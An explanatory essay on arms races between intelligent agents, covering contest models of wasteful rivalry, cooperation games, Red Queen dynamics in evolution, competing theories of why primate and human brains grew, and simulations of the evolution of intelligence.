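# Arms races between intelligent agents, and whether restraint or cooperation can hold

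## Competing with nature and competing with other minds

In an arms race between intelligent agents, each side's improvement makes it worthwhile for the other side to improve. The agents can be animals, people, firms or computer programs. Biologists use the idea to explain why cheetahs and impalas both run so fast, economists have a mathematical theory of rivals who spend money to win a prize, and computer scientists train programs by making them play against each other. The subject also includes cases where rivals avoid a race by holding back or cooperating, and much of the research concerns why races develop in some cases and not in others.

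A cognitive strategy is a way of choosing actions that relies on memory, prediction or reasoning. Running one takes resources, such as energy for brains, salaries for analysts or electricity for computers. An agent can use a cognitive strategy to get more out of its surroundings or to gain an advantage over other agents that are also thinking.

A nut does not get harder when a monkey finds a better stone for cracking it, so the monkey keeps its advantage, as does any monkey that copies it. Likewise, winters do not get colder because people have learned to sew. A rival is different because its behaviour depends on what it expects from you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates this with a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third.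 If he is alone, he takes the safe bridge. If a pursuer with a gun is waiting on the far bank, able to watch one bridge, she will expect him at the safe one, so the bridge with the rocks looks better. But she can work that out too, which makes the bridge with the cobras look better, and the reasoning continues without end because she can find any reason he finds for choosing a particular bridge.

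The solution is to choose at random, with the right odds. If the pursuer wants him dead by whatever means, the fugitive does best to take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, while she watches them about 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. He then survives about 60% of the time. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no one gains by changing only their own strategy. The fugitive should use the safest bridge least, whereas with no pursuer he would always use it. Her presence lowers his chance of survival from 100% to about 60%, although the rocks and snakes are no more dangerous than before.

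Something similar holds for evolution, where nobody need reason at all. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, point out that physical surroundings tend to change slowly, within limits and in no particular direction, whereas an enemy's changes usually push an organism away from where it would do best. They describe an experiment with a virus that infects bacteria. Some of the viruses faced bacteria that were free to evolve; others faced bacteria that did not evolve. The viruses with evolving opponents ended up twice as far, genetically, from their common ancestor. (That measures how much they changed. It does not show that they were any better off.)

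### Skills that add and skills that divide

Whether a skill produces anything is a separate question from whether the other side adapts. Theft is the clearest case of a skill that produces nothing. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that theft itself only moves money from victim to thief, so the total stays the same. The loss is the time and equipment that would-be thieves use up beforehand, even if they never steal anything, a point restated in *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017). Queller and Strassmann note that victims add to the loss by using locks, alarms and guards and by avoiding some places. Trees in a forest have the same problem. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) explains that each tree gains light by outgrowing its neighbours, but they all end up taller, with the same average sunlight and much more wood to maintain.

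The prize can be fixed or growing whether an agent faces adaptive rivals or passive surroundings. Two gatherers can strip the same hillside of nuts without thinking about each other, yet each takes nuts the other could have had. Trading partners constantly anticipate and adapt to each other, and both may come out ahead. Most real skills can both add to the total and take from others. A good tracker brings home meat that nobody else would have found, but once the herd thins out, his kills start to leave less for his neighbours. Reading other people's intentions is useful for both teaching and swindling them. Measuring how much an extra unit of cleverness adds to the total, relative to the resources it requires, is therefore more useful than sorting skills into two categories.

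### Two agents and a prize of 100

Economists call the basic model a contest. As Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, defines it, a contest has a set of agents, a prize, the efforts they make before anyone receives it, the cost of those efforts, and a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. Let two agents spend x and y on cleverness, and let each win a prize of 100 with probability equal to its share of the total spending. If neither spends anything, they toss a coin. The first agent expects to net

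$$100\,\frac{x}{x+y}-x.$$

One more unit of spending costs it 1 and raises its expected winnings by 100y/(x+y)², so it should go on spending until that figure has fallen to 1. The same goes for its rival, with x and y swapped. At the equilibrium, then,

$$100y=(x+y)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 100x=(x+y)^2,$$

which can only both hold if x = y. Substituting gives 100x = 4x², so x = 25. Each agent spends 25, wins half the time, and nets 50 − 25 = 25. Had neither spent anything, each would have netted 50. Their chances are the same in both cases, and half the prize has gone on keeping them the same.

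Rearranging the condition shows that the first agent's best reply to any y is 10√y − y. If both agents start by spending 1, the best reply is 9, which wins nine times in ten and nets 81 instead of 49. The best reply to 9 is 21, the best reply to 21 is about 24.8, and the spending eventually settles at 25. This is escalation, which means spending more on outdoing rivals because they have spent more. In this model it stops. The best reply to a rival who spends 36 is 24, and the best reply to one who spends 100 is to spend nothing.

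The same reasoning applies to n agents, except that each now faces the combined spending of n − 1 others. Each spends 100(n − 1)/n², for a total of 100(n − 1)/n. Three agents spend about 67 between them. Ten agents spend 9 each, or 90 in all, and each nets 1 when it could have netted 10 if none had spent anything. As the number of agents grows, each spends less, so the race may look milder to each of them, but their total spending uses up more of the prize.

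These figures depend on how far spending decides the outcome. In a version that Corchón reports, an agent's weight in the draw can rise less than in proportion to its spending. If weight rises with the square root of spending, two agents spend 12.5 each, and if luck alone decides the outcome, they spend nothing. If the biggest spender always wins, the agents do best to vary their spending at random, as the fugitive varied his choice of bridge. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, shows that total spending in such contests never exceeds the prize on average, but does exceed it in between 44% and 50% of individual contests. Agents can therefore spend more in total than the prize is worth even when none of them has miscalculated.

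### Why one agent's restraint fails

Restraint means not making an available move or investment that would give an agent an advantage over its rivals. If both agents in the contest spend nothing, they both do very well, but neither has a reason to keep holding back, because either could spend 1, win for certain and net 99 instead of 50. If only one holds back while the other spends 25, the one holding back loses the prize and gets nothing, whereas matching the other's spending would have netted 25.

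If the agents can choose only between spending nothing and spending 25, the contest becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by defecting (here, spending) whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate (here, spend nothing). The snowdrift game is a milder version. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth 50 to each, and clearing the road takes 30 worth of effort, which they split if both shovel. Each driver would rather sit in the car while the other shovels, but if the other refuses, shoveling alone is better than staying stuck all night. The best reply to a defector is therefore to cooperate, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

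| What the two players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 50 each | 35 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | cooperator 0, defector 75 | cooperator 20, defector 50 |
| Both defect | 25 each | 0 each |

The games also have different outcomes when no one is choosing and successful behaviour spreads through breeding or imitation. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Take a large population whose members meet in random pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is stable because a rare cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 25. Cooperation can be displaced, since a rare defector among cooperators earns 75 to their 50. In the snowdrift game, a rare shoveller among idlers earns 20 to their 0, and a rare idler among shovellers earns 50 to their 35. Neither type can take over completely,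 and the population settles where four in seven shovel. Everyone then averages about 29, which is well above the 0 of universal idling but short of the 35 each would earn if all shovelled.

Which game a real rivalry resembles therefore matters a good deal, but the payoffs are often hard to measure. The prisoner's dilemma does show that rivals can waste resources without being malicious or stupid. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that AI systems can conflict when their users' interests diverge, even if every system faithfully serves its own user. All of this assumes that the agents meet only once. If they expect to meet again, each can make its future restraint depend on the other's restraint now, which changes the expected payoff of each choice.

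### When the race also produces something

So far the spending has produced nothing useful, but rivals competing for a contract may produce some useful research. Suppose every unit anyone spends adds an amount a to the prize, with a below 1. An agent that spends x while its rival spends y receives, on average, a share x/(x + y) of the added a(x + y), which equals ax. It therefore loses only 1 − a, instead of 1, on each unit it spends on cleverness, and equilibrium spending rises from 25 to 25/(1 − a).

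With a = 0.5, each agent spends 50 and the prize grows to 150. Each takes 75 on average and nets 25 after subtracting its spending, the same as before. With a = 0.9, each spends 250 and the prize reaches 550, but each still nets 25. The agents compete away everything the spending produces. Both would do better by spending nothing, which would leave them with 50 each, because each unit they spend adds less than one unit to the prize. Spending breaks even for the pair only when a reaches 1, and at that point the model puts no limit on how much they spend.

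Constant returns are a special case, though, and competition does better under the more realistic assumption that returns diminish. Suppose the prize is 100 plus 20 times the square root of total spending. The best joint plan is for each agent to spend 50, which raises the prize to 300 and leaves each with 100. If they compete, each spends about 159 and nets about 70. That is better than the 50 each would get if neither spent anything, but it takes roughly three times the spending of the joint plan. One agent can't fix this alone, because if it stops at 50 while the other still spends 159, it nets only about 43. Chung (1996) showed more generally, in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, that total effort is socially excessive even though each agent's effort benefits the others. Restraint in such a case therefore means stopping earlier rather than making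 no effort at all.

### From the Red Queen to arms races

The biological version of the idea came from a puzzle in the fossil record. In "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973), the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that within groups of related species, from single-celled plankton to mammals, the chance of extinction hardly depended on how long a species had existed (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). This was puzzling because, if evolution keeps improving species, older lineages should be harder to kill off. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also improving. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay where she is. Red Queen dynamics are continual change that leaves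 competitors no better off relative to one another.

The fossil law has held up less well than the metaphor. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that critics have questioned the strength of the evidence, and random physical disasters would also produce a constant risk of extinction. Solé describes a rival "Court Jester" view, in which unpredictable changes in climate and geology drive most evolution, and suggests that the Red Queen may explain evolution over short periods and the Court Jester over long ones.

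In 1979 the biologists Dawkins and Krebs brought the arms race metaphor closer to a theory in *Arms races between and within species*. They classified races by whether the two sides are doing the same thing (symmetric) or different things (asymmetric), and by whether they belong to the same species. Cuckoos and the birds they trick into raising their young are in an asymmetric race between species. Dawkins and Krebs argued that symmetric races between species probably matter little, because competing species tend to evolve different ways of life. Members of one species have less room to diverge, since they need much the same food and mates. Dawkins and Krebs thought that symmetric races within a species, such as males fighting males, might even drive lineages extinct. Rivalry in cleverness among members of one species is also a symmetric race of this kind.

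They also proposed the "life–dinner principle", which holds that selection should act more strongly on prey than on predators, and so keep prey ahead, because prey that loses a chase dies while the predator only misses a meal. The argument went largely unchecked for decades. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) put it into equations in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* and found that other factors can easily override it. Prey usually far outnumber their predators, so an individual may seldom face an attack, and selection on its defences can then be weaker than selection on the predator's skill. The pressure a rival exerts depends on how often an animal meets it as well as on what is at stake. By that reasoning, companions an animal deals with every day could shape its mind more than a lethal enemy it rarely sees.

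Dawkins and Krebs thought that an arms race need not escalate for ever. One side may wipe out the other, or reach its own optimum and keep the other from reaching one. Both may settle into an arrangement that suits them, as flowers and bees have, or they may cycle without end. Laboratory work shows that the burden of an adaptation can limit escalation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe bacteria that grew more resistant and viruses that grew more infectious for a long time, until the accumulating burden of resistance weakened the bacteria's response. After that, different types replaced one another with no further rise in either trait. In poor soil, where resistance is a greater burden, the same pair never escalated. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) presents a simple game with three species. All three adapt continuously in only a small minority of the possible outcomes,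 and cooperation among species can enlarge the pool of resources. A count of possible outcomes in a model is weak evidence of how common each is in nature, but it is a reason not to treat perpetual racing as the default.

The contest rests on the assumptions that there is a prize to fight over and that outdoing rivals is the best use of cleverness. Does the pressure to be clever shift from surroundings to rivals, as in the social theory of human intelligence? If so, does the race continue, or do drawbacks and diminishing returns stop it, as they did at 25? Can agents remain restrained when each would gain by abandoning restraint?

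## Did social competition drive human intelligence?

Our own ancestors are the best-known case in which rivals are said to have replaced nature as the main reason to be clever. Hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, had small brains for most of their history. In *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, a survey of 193 fossils, skull capacity stays around half a litre or less, only slightly more than a great ape's today, until about two million years ago. It then climbs to well over a litre in our own genus, *Homo*. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so the extra tissue must have brought a large advantage. Biologists disagree about whether that advantage came mainly from getting food and surviving the climate, from learning from other people, or from outwitting them.

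### From social chess to ecological dominance

In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that apes need their intelligence chiefly for dealing with one another. He thought finding food in a forest was too easy to explain what apes can do in laboratory tests. He compared social life to chess, where the value of a move depends on the reply. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in their 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that primates (monkeys, apes, lemurs and their relatives) evolved their intelligence by competing for food and mates within their groups. Much of the evidence for it concerns deception. In one of Byrne and Whiten's examples, a young baboon watched an adult female dig up a root, then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased her off, and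 he ate the root.

Dunbar and Shultz (2017) note in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* that species which deceive more often also have a relatively larger neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. They object, however, that the hypothesis doesn't explain why primates would live in groups if their companions mostly exploit them. According to the social brain hypothesis, which Dunbar developed in the 1990s, primates band together against predators and then need large brains, in large part to keep their allies. Holding the group together is difficult because its members compete for food and want to travel and rest at different times.

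Neither hypothesis explains why humans became so much more intelligent than other primates. Hominin groups were probably no larger than those of other apes, as Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) point out in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. They take their explanation from the zoologist Richard Alexander, who set it out in two essays in 1989 and 1990.

In Alexander's account, hominins got better at dealing with predators, hunger and climate until they reached ecological dominance, in which a species controls its surroundings so well that its own members become its main obstacle. A species can thrive without reaching this point. Flinn and colleagues give the examples of cold viruses and kudzu, a fast-spreading vine, which are still shaped mostly by outside forces. Lions also fall short, because they have few predators but can still starve. As fewer hominins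 died from outside causes and their numbers grew, survival and breeding came to depend more on dealings with other hominins, and humans became, in Alexander's phrase, "their own principal hostile force of nature".

Winning such contests took more than strength, because several weak individuals could gang up on a strong one. Success depended on the quality of your alliance and your place within it. That rewarded language, the ability to mentally rehearse a quarrel, and theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others and predict what they will do. These skills set off an arms race, because reading a rival's intentions helps most if you read them better than he reads yours. As the average hominin improved, each individual had to improve too just to keep the same chance of success.

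Flinn and colleagues think that this race lacked the usual limits. A showy tail wins a male guppy more mates, but it also attracts predators. Hunting parties gain little from adding members beyond a fairly small size. Alliances between groups could keep growing, though, and the skills that held them together also helped with getting food. Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022), in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, go further. They accept that the demands of growing and maintaining brain tissue may limit brain size, but argue that psychological arms races can in principle go on indefinitely because they depend on how the brain is organised. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an arms race can stop without an outside limit, as spending did at 25 each in the contest for a prize of 100. Learning to manipulate people takes years, and the gains from doing so are limited.

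### What the fossils can show

The theory predicts that ecological dominance appears before or while brains get larger, and that stable couples and alliances between males do not come before larger brains. It also predicts that intelligence increases most in rich, crowded places, where there are many rivals, whereas a theory based on hardship would predict the largest increase where life is harshest.

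Flinn and colleagues find roughly this pattern. *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.8 million years ago, with smaller jaws and teeth than its predecessors, more meat in its diet and more regular use of tools. Early members of the species had brains of about 600 to 1,060 cubic centimetres, compared with 340 to 560 in the older australopithecines. By 1.7 million years ago hominins had spread as far as Georgia, in the Caucasus. Males and females also became closer in size, and in living primates a smaller difference tends to go with monogamy and alliances between males. Later advances in getting food, such as spears by 400,000 years ago and bows by about 12,000, did not coincide with similar jumps in brain size. Flinn and colleagues also see no obvious link between brain size and climate. Every hominin species except ours has died out, as one might expect if they all competed for the same way of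 life.

Most of this fits other theories nearly as well. A species that starts eating better food can support a bigger brain whatever it uses the brain for, and Flinn and colleagues accept that the first brain growth in *Homo* also supports explanations based on hunting and foraging. They write that the failure of any one component would falsify the whole model, but the model allows dominance to come either before larger brains or together with them, which makes it hard to refute when the dates are this rough. The climate also changed at about the right time to help explain brain growth. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* links the largest jump in brain size, about 80%, to a period when short-lived lakes covered more of the East African Rift than at any other time in the record.

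The most direct evidence that rivalry drove intelligence comes from crowding. Across 175 hominin skulls between 1.9 million and 10,000 years old, a rough estimate of population density predicted skull capacity better than latitude, parasites, temperature or past swings in climate did. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) draws on this pattern in calling the evidence for ecological causes relatively weak. But in the same data, variable climates and temperatures were also associated with larger skulls, which is evidence against the claim that climate and brain size are unrelated. Crowding doesn't necessarily mean competition, because people in a crowded region have more partners and more people to learn from as well as more rivals. Larger brains could also have caused the crowding, since clever foragers can feed more people from the same valley.

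Brain anatomy provides only weak evidence that social competition drove human intelligence. If rivals drove the brain's growth, the parts that people use for social problems should have changed most. Flinn and colleagues point to the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, in a region that helps people recall their past and imagine their future. The right frontal pole has nearly three times as many neurons in humans as in great apes. But the whole human brain is two to three times as large as our closest relatives' brains, so the difference may be in proportion to overall brain size. The prefrontal cortex, the larger region around the frontal pole, has expanded only about 10% more than the rest of the brain. Flinn and colleagues concede that hunting could have favoured the same kind of working memory as social competition.

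### Food, teaching and teamwork

Getting food can be an arms race too, but one in which humans have a lasting advantage. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) builds on a theory by the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators have to evolve ways around these defences, but people can invent a trap or a way of soaking out a poison within a lifetime. The prey can respond only over many generations, so cleverness keeps its value.

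People can also share this sort of know-how without losing it, unlike food. Pinker thinks that language, cooperation and know-how each made the others more useful. This gives his theory a feedback loop of its own, in which people mostly benefit when their neighbours improve. The skills take a long time to learn. Among hunter-gatherers, men eat more than they bring in until about 18, and they are most productive at 32. Pinker takes this as a sign that childhood is an apprenticeship in getting food. Flinn and colleagues explain long childhoods mainly as practice for social competition, so the length of childhood doesn't show which theory is right.

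Other researchers give the main role to cultural learning. A child who can work out what an adult is trying to do will learn faster, so mind-reading may have spread because it helped people learn rather than because it helped them cheat. Larger brains can hold more of what others have discovered, and as discoveries accumulate, a larger brain becomes more useful. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* points out that both rivalry and cultural learning can produce feedback strong enough to explain how quickly hominin brains grew.

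The philosopher Kim Sterelny takes a position between Alexander's and the ecological ones in *Social intelligence, human intelligence and niche construction* (2007). He agrees that hominins largely created the conditions they had to adapt to, since a changing climate affects many lineages and only one of them became human. But he thinks their natural surroundings kept selecting for intelligence, while the social world affected which dangers and opportunities each person met. Hominins faced hunger and danger together, using tools and information from their elders. Groups that cooperated well could get food that nobody could get alone, which made both cooperation and expertise more valuable.

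Whether social competition drove human intelligence depends largely on how hominins were affected by having cleverer neighbours. If cleverer neighbours mostly lowered their chances, hominins were in something like a contest for a fixed prize. But if cleverer neighbours mostly increased what everyone could get, brains could have grown without much of an arms race. Large brains, language and long childhoods are compatible with both explanations.

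### Comparing living species

Since humans evolved only once, researchers look for similar patterns in other animals. They test whether diet or social life predicts brain size across many species, after allowing for body size. They must also allow for ancestry, since two related monkey species may both have large brains only because their common ancestor did. The usual method, phylogenetic least squares, treats data from close relatives as partly repeating the same evidence.

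In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), DeCasien, Williams and Higham applied this method to more than 140 primate species, a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. Group size, social system and mating system did not explain the differences in brain size. In an informal account, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien writes that earlier results contradicted each other. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another in species where both sexes have several mates. Both research teams took their results as support for the social brain hypothesis.

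Fruit could matter in two ways. It ripens in scattered places and often needs peeling or cracking, so finding and eating it may take more thought than eating leaves. It also contains more energy than leaves, so it could supply the energy for a large brain without being the reason to have one.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the usual method assumes brains adapt instantly to a new way of life. A monkey species whose ancestors began eating leaves only recently may still have a brain the size of a fruit eater's. They analysed 128 species with a model in which adaptation takes time. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain.

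The individual effects look large because the model projects them over all 73 million years of primate history. Among species that do not specialise in leaves, brains would end up about three times as large where both sexes have several mates as where females live apart and each male's range covers several of them. Where both sexes have several mates, switching to leaves would cut brain size by almost half, but the standard error is nearly as large as the effect. Doubling group size would make brains 2.7% smaller, the opposite of what a simple version of the social brain hypothesis predicts. Grabowski and colleagues suspect that leaf eaters' brains shrank because their large guts took up the energy. If so, the difference between leaf and fruit eaters is weak evidence of how much thought it takes to find fruit.

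Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared 83 primates and 85 carnivores. In primates, the number of food types a species eats predicted brain size better than any social measure did, though the best model also included group size. In that model, a group ten times as large is associated with a brain about 10% larger, and each additional food type with a brain about 5% larger. A model with no social measure fitted almost as well. The social brain hypothesis predicts the clearest effect in the neocortex, but the best model of neocortex size included no social measure. It did include diet, but fruit eaters had smaller neocortices than leaf eaters, which fits poorly with the idea that eating fruit requires more thought.

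Chambers and colleagues found no support for the social brain hypothesis in carnivores. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* also reports no link between social life and overall brain size, but it does report a link between social life and the size of the cerebrum, measured as the brain without the brain stem, cerebellum and olfactory bulbs. The answer can therefore depend on which part of the brain researchers measure.

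Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a more distant comparison. Most live alone and die after breeding, and many eat one another, yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates for their size. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026), Basava, Bendixen and colleagues analysed 79 species. Those living on or near the seabed, which is generally richer in food and more varied than open water, had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger after allowing for body size (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species that gather in groups had brains 0.26 standard deviations smaller, though the interval (−0.60 to 0.17) includes no difference. So a large brain can evolve without much social life. But schooling squid are not known to form the shifting alliances Alexander had in mind, and Basava and colleagues do not interpret their correlations as causal.

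### Which way the cause runs

Even if primates in larger groups always had larger brains, the correlation could have several explanations. Life in a large group might require a larger brain, or a species that evolved a large brain for finding food might then be able to hold a larger group together. Rich food could also support both large groups and large brains without either causing the other. Moreover, animals don't inherit a group size. As Shultz and Dunbar (2022) point out in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, group size results from heritable traits such as tolerance and aggression.

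Shultz and Dunbar tried to separate these possibilities with path analysis, which looks for the network of links that best accounts for a set of correlations. A larger neocortex predicted larger groups. Fruit eating was associated with a smaller neocortex but a larger rest of the brain, much as Chambers and colleagues found. Shultz and Dunbar also argue that timing suggests social demands came first, because primates began to live in stable groups when they became active by day, whereas tool use and the extraction of hidden foods appeared later and in only a few lineages. But fruit eating is old too. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the common ancestor of monkeys and apes probably lived on fruit.

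Path analysis also relies on correlations. No experiment has enlarged the groups of one primate species and tracked how its brain evolved, so *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024) recommends simulating interventions in mathematical models instead.

Brain size is a weak measure of cleverness as well. Most of these comparisons use brain size relative to body size. In Shultz and Dunbar's review of 44 studies, performance on cognitive tasks and inventive behaviour was associated with absolute brain size in eight of nine cases, but with relative brain size in only three of nine. Measures of social life were associated with the ratio of the neocortex to the rest of the brain in all six cases, and with relative brain size in seven of fifteen. Eating leaves was associated with a small relative brain size in six of seven. Researchers can therefore reach opposite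 conclusions partly because they measure different things. These counts are rough evidence, since many of the studies share the same brain measurements and some don't report their negative results. Dunbar also has a stake in the hypothesis that the counts support. Even so, the distinction between absolute and relative size weakens the claim that diet explains differences in intelligence, because the evidence for diet comes mainly from relative size.

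Relative brain size can also change when only the body does. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) reports that primates' bodies tend to grow first and their brains later, so a lineage that has recently become heavier can look small-brained for a while. Neuron count matters too. Crows and parrots have small brains, but their neurons are so densely packed that some researchers think these birds rival primates in processing power. Measuring what animals can do would be better, but researchers have run the relevant tests on fewer than two dozen of the 250 or so primate species.

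The evidence for a link with social life is somewhat stronger when researchers measure cognition more broadly. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition across species, within species, and in studies of development. Comparisons within a species avoid some of the problems with ancestry and body size, but they don't show that competition is responsible, because an animal with more companions also has more chances to learn from them.

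### Did the race run away?

A self-reinforcing arms race might be expected to speed up. Miller and colleagues, in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, found that brain growth accelerated in early human evolution, and that the human brain is much larger than expected even after allowing for body size and ancestry. This makes it less likely that a single external cause, such as one change in climate, explains all of the growth. But cultural learning and Sterelny's feedback loop between cooperation and skill would also speed up over time.

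Brain size also stopped increasing about 50,000 years ago in the data that Flinn and colleagues use, although people surely went on competing. Perhaps a larger brain would have taken too much energy or made birth too dangerous, and the rivalry continued through language, social organisation and weapons. Crespi and colleagues allow for something like this when they distinguish the brain's organisation from its size. If they are right, brain size is a poor measure of how intense the race was, and its growth is weaker evidence that there was a race at all.

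Nobody has yet measured the shift that Alexander described. His claim is about how much natural selection came from other hominins rather than from everything else, but the comparative studies record what animals eat and whom they live with. Writing for TheScienceBreaker, a website where scientists summarise their work, DeCasien and colleagues suggest that diet may have mattered at least as much as social life in human evolution, and that skills for hunting and cooking may have come first and made later social skills possible. That is also a conjecture. Plausibly, better food made it possible to sustain large brains, and dealing with other people became one of their main uses. The evidence does not show that nature stopped mattering, or that outdoing other people mattered more than working with them and learning from them.

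## What happens when the race is simulated

Researchers can use a computer model to test whether rivalry alone would lead to larger brains. They set the drawbacks and benefits of intelligence, let a simulated population breed for thousands of generations, then change one assumption and see what difference it makes. The results can show that an explanation is internally consistent and roughly how much time it needs, but not that brains actually evolved that way. They may also depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

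### Learning tricks to win mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates populations of roughly 50 to 150 individuals in which males use learned strategies to compete with other males for mates. Genes control learning ability, which determines how easily a male picks up a strategy from others, and capacity, which limits how many strategies he can hold. Both traits start at zero. Occasionally a male invents a strategy, which others may copy. More valuable strategies tend to be harder to learn.

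A male's chance of winning a contest depends on how far the total value of his strategies exceeds his opponent's. Strategies that both males know cancel out, so a strategy stops being an advantage once everybody has learned it. A male who loses all his contests has access to no females, one who wins half has access to one on average, and one who wins them all has access to 5, 10 or 20, depending on the run. Large brains also reduce survival, because both traits lower a child's chance of reaching adulthood. The survival formula gives a child with both traits at their maximum 78% of the chance of a child with neither. Daughters carry the same genes and have the same reduction in survival, although only males compete.

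Gavrilets and Vose found that under realistic conditions almost nothing happens for the first 5,000 to 25,000 generations or so. A male gains nothing from learning easily if he can't store strategies, or from having room for strategies if he can't learn them. Even a male with both traits needs someone nearby to have invented a strategy that he can copy. Until chance brings all this together, selection works against both traits. This dormant phase is shorter in larger populations, which produce more new mutations.

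Once males start learning from one another, both traits reach substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. Good learners keep more strategies in circulation, which makes the ability to learn even more useful. Gavrilets and Vose put the overall time scale at 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years a generation. Hominin brains grew for about two million years, which was enough time for this process.

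The rise ends in a plateau, which Gavrilets and Vose attribute to the survival disadvantage of large brains. That explains why learning ability settles far below its maximum, but capacity climbs close to the ceiling programmed into the model. In one set of runs with a ceiling of 64 strategies, average capacity was 57 and average learning ability was 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the most successful male could win 20 females. When he could win only 5, the averages were 47.5 and 0.30. According to the survival formula, brains like these lower a child's chance of survival by only 8% to 11%, so it is unclear whether this disadvantage would have stopped capacity at this point without the ceiling.

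Gavrilets and Vose suggest that people's cognitive abilities may decline in modern societies, where social success no longer brings men as many extra children. But in their model, intelligence is useful only for winning mates, and they warn against applying the model directly to human history.

### Playing against other clever players

In Gavrilets and Vose's model, a strategy has a fixed value, and rivals can copy it but can't invent a countermove. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, made a strategy's value depend on what the other players do. Each of their 50 individuals has a small neural network, made of simple computing units called neurons that are loosely modelled on brain cells. The network uses what both players earned in the last round to set the probability of cooperating in the next. Mutations add and remove neurons, up to ten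 that compute and ten that store a memory of earlier rounds. An individual with no neurons always cooperates or always defects.

Each individual plays a repeated game with every other. Those who earn more, after a deduction that grows with their number of neurons, have more offspring. McNally and colleagues ran the model ten times with the prisoner's dilemma and ten times with the snowdrift game, for 50,000 generations each. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 6 each per round and two defectors earn 2 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 1. In the snowdrift game, two cooperators earn 5 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 8 and the cooperator earns 2.

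McNally and colleagues measured how strongly neurons were associated with reproductive success in each generation. The association was strongest as cooperation rose above its equilibrium in a single game, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and was 23% in their snowdrift game. If everyone always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is to defect as well, which requires no neurons. In a mixed population, a player who can recognise cooperators can get a payoff of 6 a round with them and avoid being exploited by the others. In the snowdrift game, neurons can also be useful while cooperation is falling, because some of the strategies that reduce it are complicated.

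High cooperation doesn't last. Once players who reward cooperation are common, unconditional cooperators do just as well in the game and avoid the penalty for neurons, so they spread. They are easy to exploit, which allows defectors to spread too, along with subtler cheats such as "false cooperators", who cooperate at first and then defect. Cooperation then collapses, and telling different kinds of players apart becomes useful again. This cycle repeats throughout the simulation.

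More intelligent populations reached higher peaks of cooperation but also varied more. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and cooperation). In the snowdrift game, the correlation was negligible (0.009). The results probably differ because different clever strategies can get started in each game. When cooperation is rare in the prisoner's dilemma, players who return cooperation meet too few cooperators to benefit, so the clever strategies that spread are mostly mean ones that behave much like constant defection. In the snowdrift game, some cooperation always survives, and friendlier strategies can build on it.

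The simulations also showed evidence of an arms race, in which complicated strategies made it worthwhile for others to be complicated. In the snowdrift game, selection for neurons grew stronger as players who copied their opponent's last move became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. Below that level, selection for neurons weakened slightly as these players became more common. McNally and colleagues add that close kinship may hold back intelligence, because relatives can evolve to cooperate unconditionally and so don't need to work out when to cooperate.

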